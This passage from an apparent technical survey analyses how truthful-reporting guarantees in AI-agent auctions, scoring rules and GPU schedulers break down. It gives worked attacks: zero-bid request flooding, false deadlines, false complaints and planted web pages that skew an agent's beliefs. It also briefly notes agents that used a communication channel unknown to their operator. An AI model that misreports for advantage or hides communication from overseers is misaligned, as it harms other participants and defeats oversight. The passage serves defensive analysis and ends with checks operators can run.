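Suppose A and B both used the same source, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A's answer is right with probability 0.8 if the source is good and 0.2 if it is bad. A cannot tell which it is, so it believes its answer has a 0.5 probability of being right. B can tell, and it honestly reports a probability of 0.7 that its own answer is right if the source is good and 0.4 if it is bad.

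Under audited pivot scoring, an honest A wins only when B reports 0.4, which means the source is bad. A is then charged 0.4 and expects a credit of only 0.2. Averaged over good and bad sources, A loses 0.1. If A reports 0.39 instead, it never wins and loses only about 0.01 on its score. Honest reporting is therefore not optimal for A even though B is honest, and A's expected payoff is below the 0.75 floor. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes B's report gives A no information about A's own answer.

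A could avoid the problem by seeing B's report first and lowering its belief to 0.2. But B could then mislead A, and a system that shows reports to honest agents may also show them to attackers.

Some evidence suggests that separately trained models share a lot of information. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five classifiers on different subsets of the available features and found average correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between their predictions. These ordinary classifiers detected fraud and network attacks and all predicted the same events, so language-model agents with different answers may be less alike.

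Wang also argues that such correlation gives calibrated agents a reason to misreport under the Brier score. That argument assumes the true probability is the average of all the agents' beliefs, but then the individual beliefs generally wouldn't be calibrated. A calibrated belief is already the agent's best estimate, so it is also the best report if the score is the only payoff. Correlation becomes a problem when selection or payment also depends on what others report, as in the example with A and B.

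### Visible reports, extra requests and the operator

Reports in a marketplace are often public. In Yang and colleagues' study, merchants saw their rivals' current listings before writing their own. An honest seller therefore has to expect rivals to respond to its claims, but the dominance proofs assume they won't. Sealed bids for computing time are easier to keep secret, although the agents in the Hugging Face incident had a channel that their operator did not know about.

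It is also hard to guarantee that separate identities belong to different owners. A2A now uses signed descriptions of agents, which make it harder to impersonate an agent. But a signature does not show that two agents have different owners, so it does not prevent the false-name attacks described earlier.

In the inference auction, an attacker may not need a second identity. Suppose bidder A has two requests that begin with the same public text and bids 10 for each. Fifty other requests share a different opening and bid 6 each. A's group has the higher average bid, so it goes first. The attacker then submits three requests that begin with A's text and bids zero for each. The average bid in A's group falls to 20/5 = 4, and A's requests move behind the other fifty.

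Bidding honestly is still A's best option, but A's gain falls from about 8.0 to 1.3. The attacker pays only the normal price of its three requests, with no auction charge, because its zero bids claim no priority. Harris and colleagues take the set of requests in each batch as given, so their proof does not cover this attack. They leave protection against collusion to future work. The attack works only if the provider batches requests from different customers together.

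The provider runs the auction and receives the payments, so it has the same motive to invent bids as the dishonest auctioneer described earlier. A customer cannot check its VCG charge without knowing the other bids. Fixed-price tiers are easier to check because the customer knows the price in advance. The experiments with these designs don't measure how real operators behave.

### Reports with later consequences

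In the repeated allocations that Dai and colleagues studied, agents misreported to change later prices. Schedulers can create a similar incentive through the information they request. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives each user of a GPU cluster a priority equal to the work remaining on the user's tasks divided by the time until their deadlines, and allocates capacity in proportion to priority.

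Suppose two users each have 100 seconds of GPU work due in 200 seconds. Both have a priority of 0.5, so they share the cluster equally. If one falsely claims that its work is due in 50 seconds, its priority rises to 2 and its share to 80 per cent. The honest user could recover its half only by making the same false claim.

The operator can avoid relying on some of these reports. *SAGA* normally uses descriptions of an agent's planned steps from the software that runs the agent, but it can also infer the steps from past requests. In tests on a 64-GPU cluster, inference was 87 per cent accurate and made tasks take 15.6 per cent longer. That delay is a rough estimate of the speed lost by not trusting the descriptions. Inferring the steps does not reveal a false deadline, however.

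In marketplaces, reputation lets rivals retaliate later. Yang and colleagues' platform ignores complaints up to a threshold, about 7.5 per cent in their setting, so that mistaken complaints don't hurt honest sellers. Above it, the penalty is proportional to

(1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is steeper for trusted sellers because buyers scrutinise their claims less. But suppose an honest seller normally receives complaints from 5 per cent of buyers, and an attacker adds false complaints that raise the rate to 10 per cent. The formula penalises a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as heavily as one with a reputation of zero. If an attacker files complaints whenever a seller undercuts it, the seller has to consider that reaction when it writes an honest listing.

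### Tampering with an honest agent's inputs

We have assumed so far that honest agents know their own types or at least have unbiased evidence about them. An attacker who can alter an agent's documents, messages or tools can make it sincerely report a false value. For other participants, this agent is equivalent to a compromised one, so their guarantees against arbitrary reports still hold, but its owner has less protection.

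An honest bidder in a second-price auction can make a loss if it is wrong about what the item is worth. The table shows an agent that bids what it believes a block is worth. The block's true value is 10.

| Believed value | Highest rival bid | Payoff from the sincere bid | Payoff from bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 15 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | −9 | 0 |

The agent can lose as much as the error in its valuation. An attacker who plants the false value and also controls a rival bidder can cause almost the full loss each time by having the rival bid just below that value. This costs the attacker nothing as long as the agent wins, and if the attacker is also the seller, it receives the agent's payment.

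Max-min fairness limits the harm to a manipulated agent. An agent misled into asking for 4 units when it needs 10 may lose units it could have used, but it cannot end up owing money. Audited pivot scoring penalizes the deceived agent for the attacker's lie. If a planted web page raises an agent's confidence from 0.3 to 0.9, and the agent displaces a rival that reported 0.8, the agent's expected payoff falls from 0.79 to −0.07. Repeated audits would eventually reveal that the agent's confidence is too high, but not whether it was dishonest or deceived.

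An attacker could also alter the description of the rules that an agent receives. Even the accurate menu description misled Claude Sonnet 5 in the earlier auction experiments, and a false one might do as much harm. Changing the calculator's payoff table in the confidence experiments could have a similar effect, since the agents relied on it to choose their reports. The tests of audited pivot scoring and the inference auction did not tamper with the agents' inputs, so they do not show how often such attacks would succeed.

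The owner can limit the loss by setting a maximum bid that the agent cannot change. With a maximum of 12, the agent in the table could lose at most 2 per block. The maximum does not help if the attacker makes the agent bid too low.

### Checks an operator can run

The answers in the second column assume a rule that is strategy-proof when all seven assumptions hold.

| Assumption | If it fails, is truth still the best reply? | What an honest participant may lose | Check |
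|---|---|---|---|
| Payments affect a stable utility | Perhaps for the owner in a single round, but the agent may not choose it, and budgets can change the answer over time | Money or places, through its own agent's errors | Change the payments in a test and see whether reports respond as predicted |
| Values are private | Not always | It may win exactly when winning is a loss | Show a test agent the other reports and see whether it revises its own estimate |
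| Reports stay hidden | Not if others react | Most of its gain, through a higher price or smaller share | Vary a test agent's reports at random and see whether rivals' reports follow |
| Each participant has one identity | Yes, unless it could gain by using several names itself | Its place and its whole gain | Merge accounts with the same payer and rerun the allocation |
| The operator follows the rule | Not in a sealed second-price auction | Nearly all of its gain | Have an outsider recompute prices from bids that participants committed to |
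| Reports have no later consequences | Not always | Future budget, reputation or capacity | Give matched test accounts different reports and compare how others treat them later |
| The agent's inputs are intact | Only if its beliefs are still correct | Up to the full error in its value, even below zero | Have a second copy estimate the value from independently obtained inputs |

Random test reports can change allocations, so the operator should run them in a copy of the system or compensate the participants they displace. An outsider should run the fifth check, because the operator cannot prove its own honesty by running it. The outsider needs the participants' records as well as the operator's logs, because an operator that invents bids can invent log entries to match.
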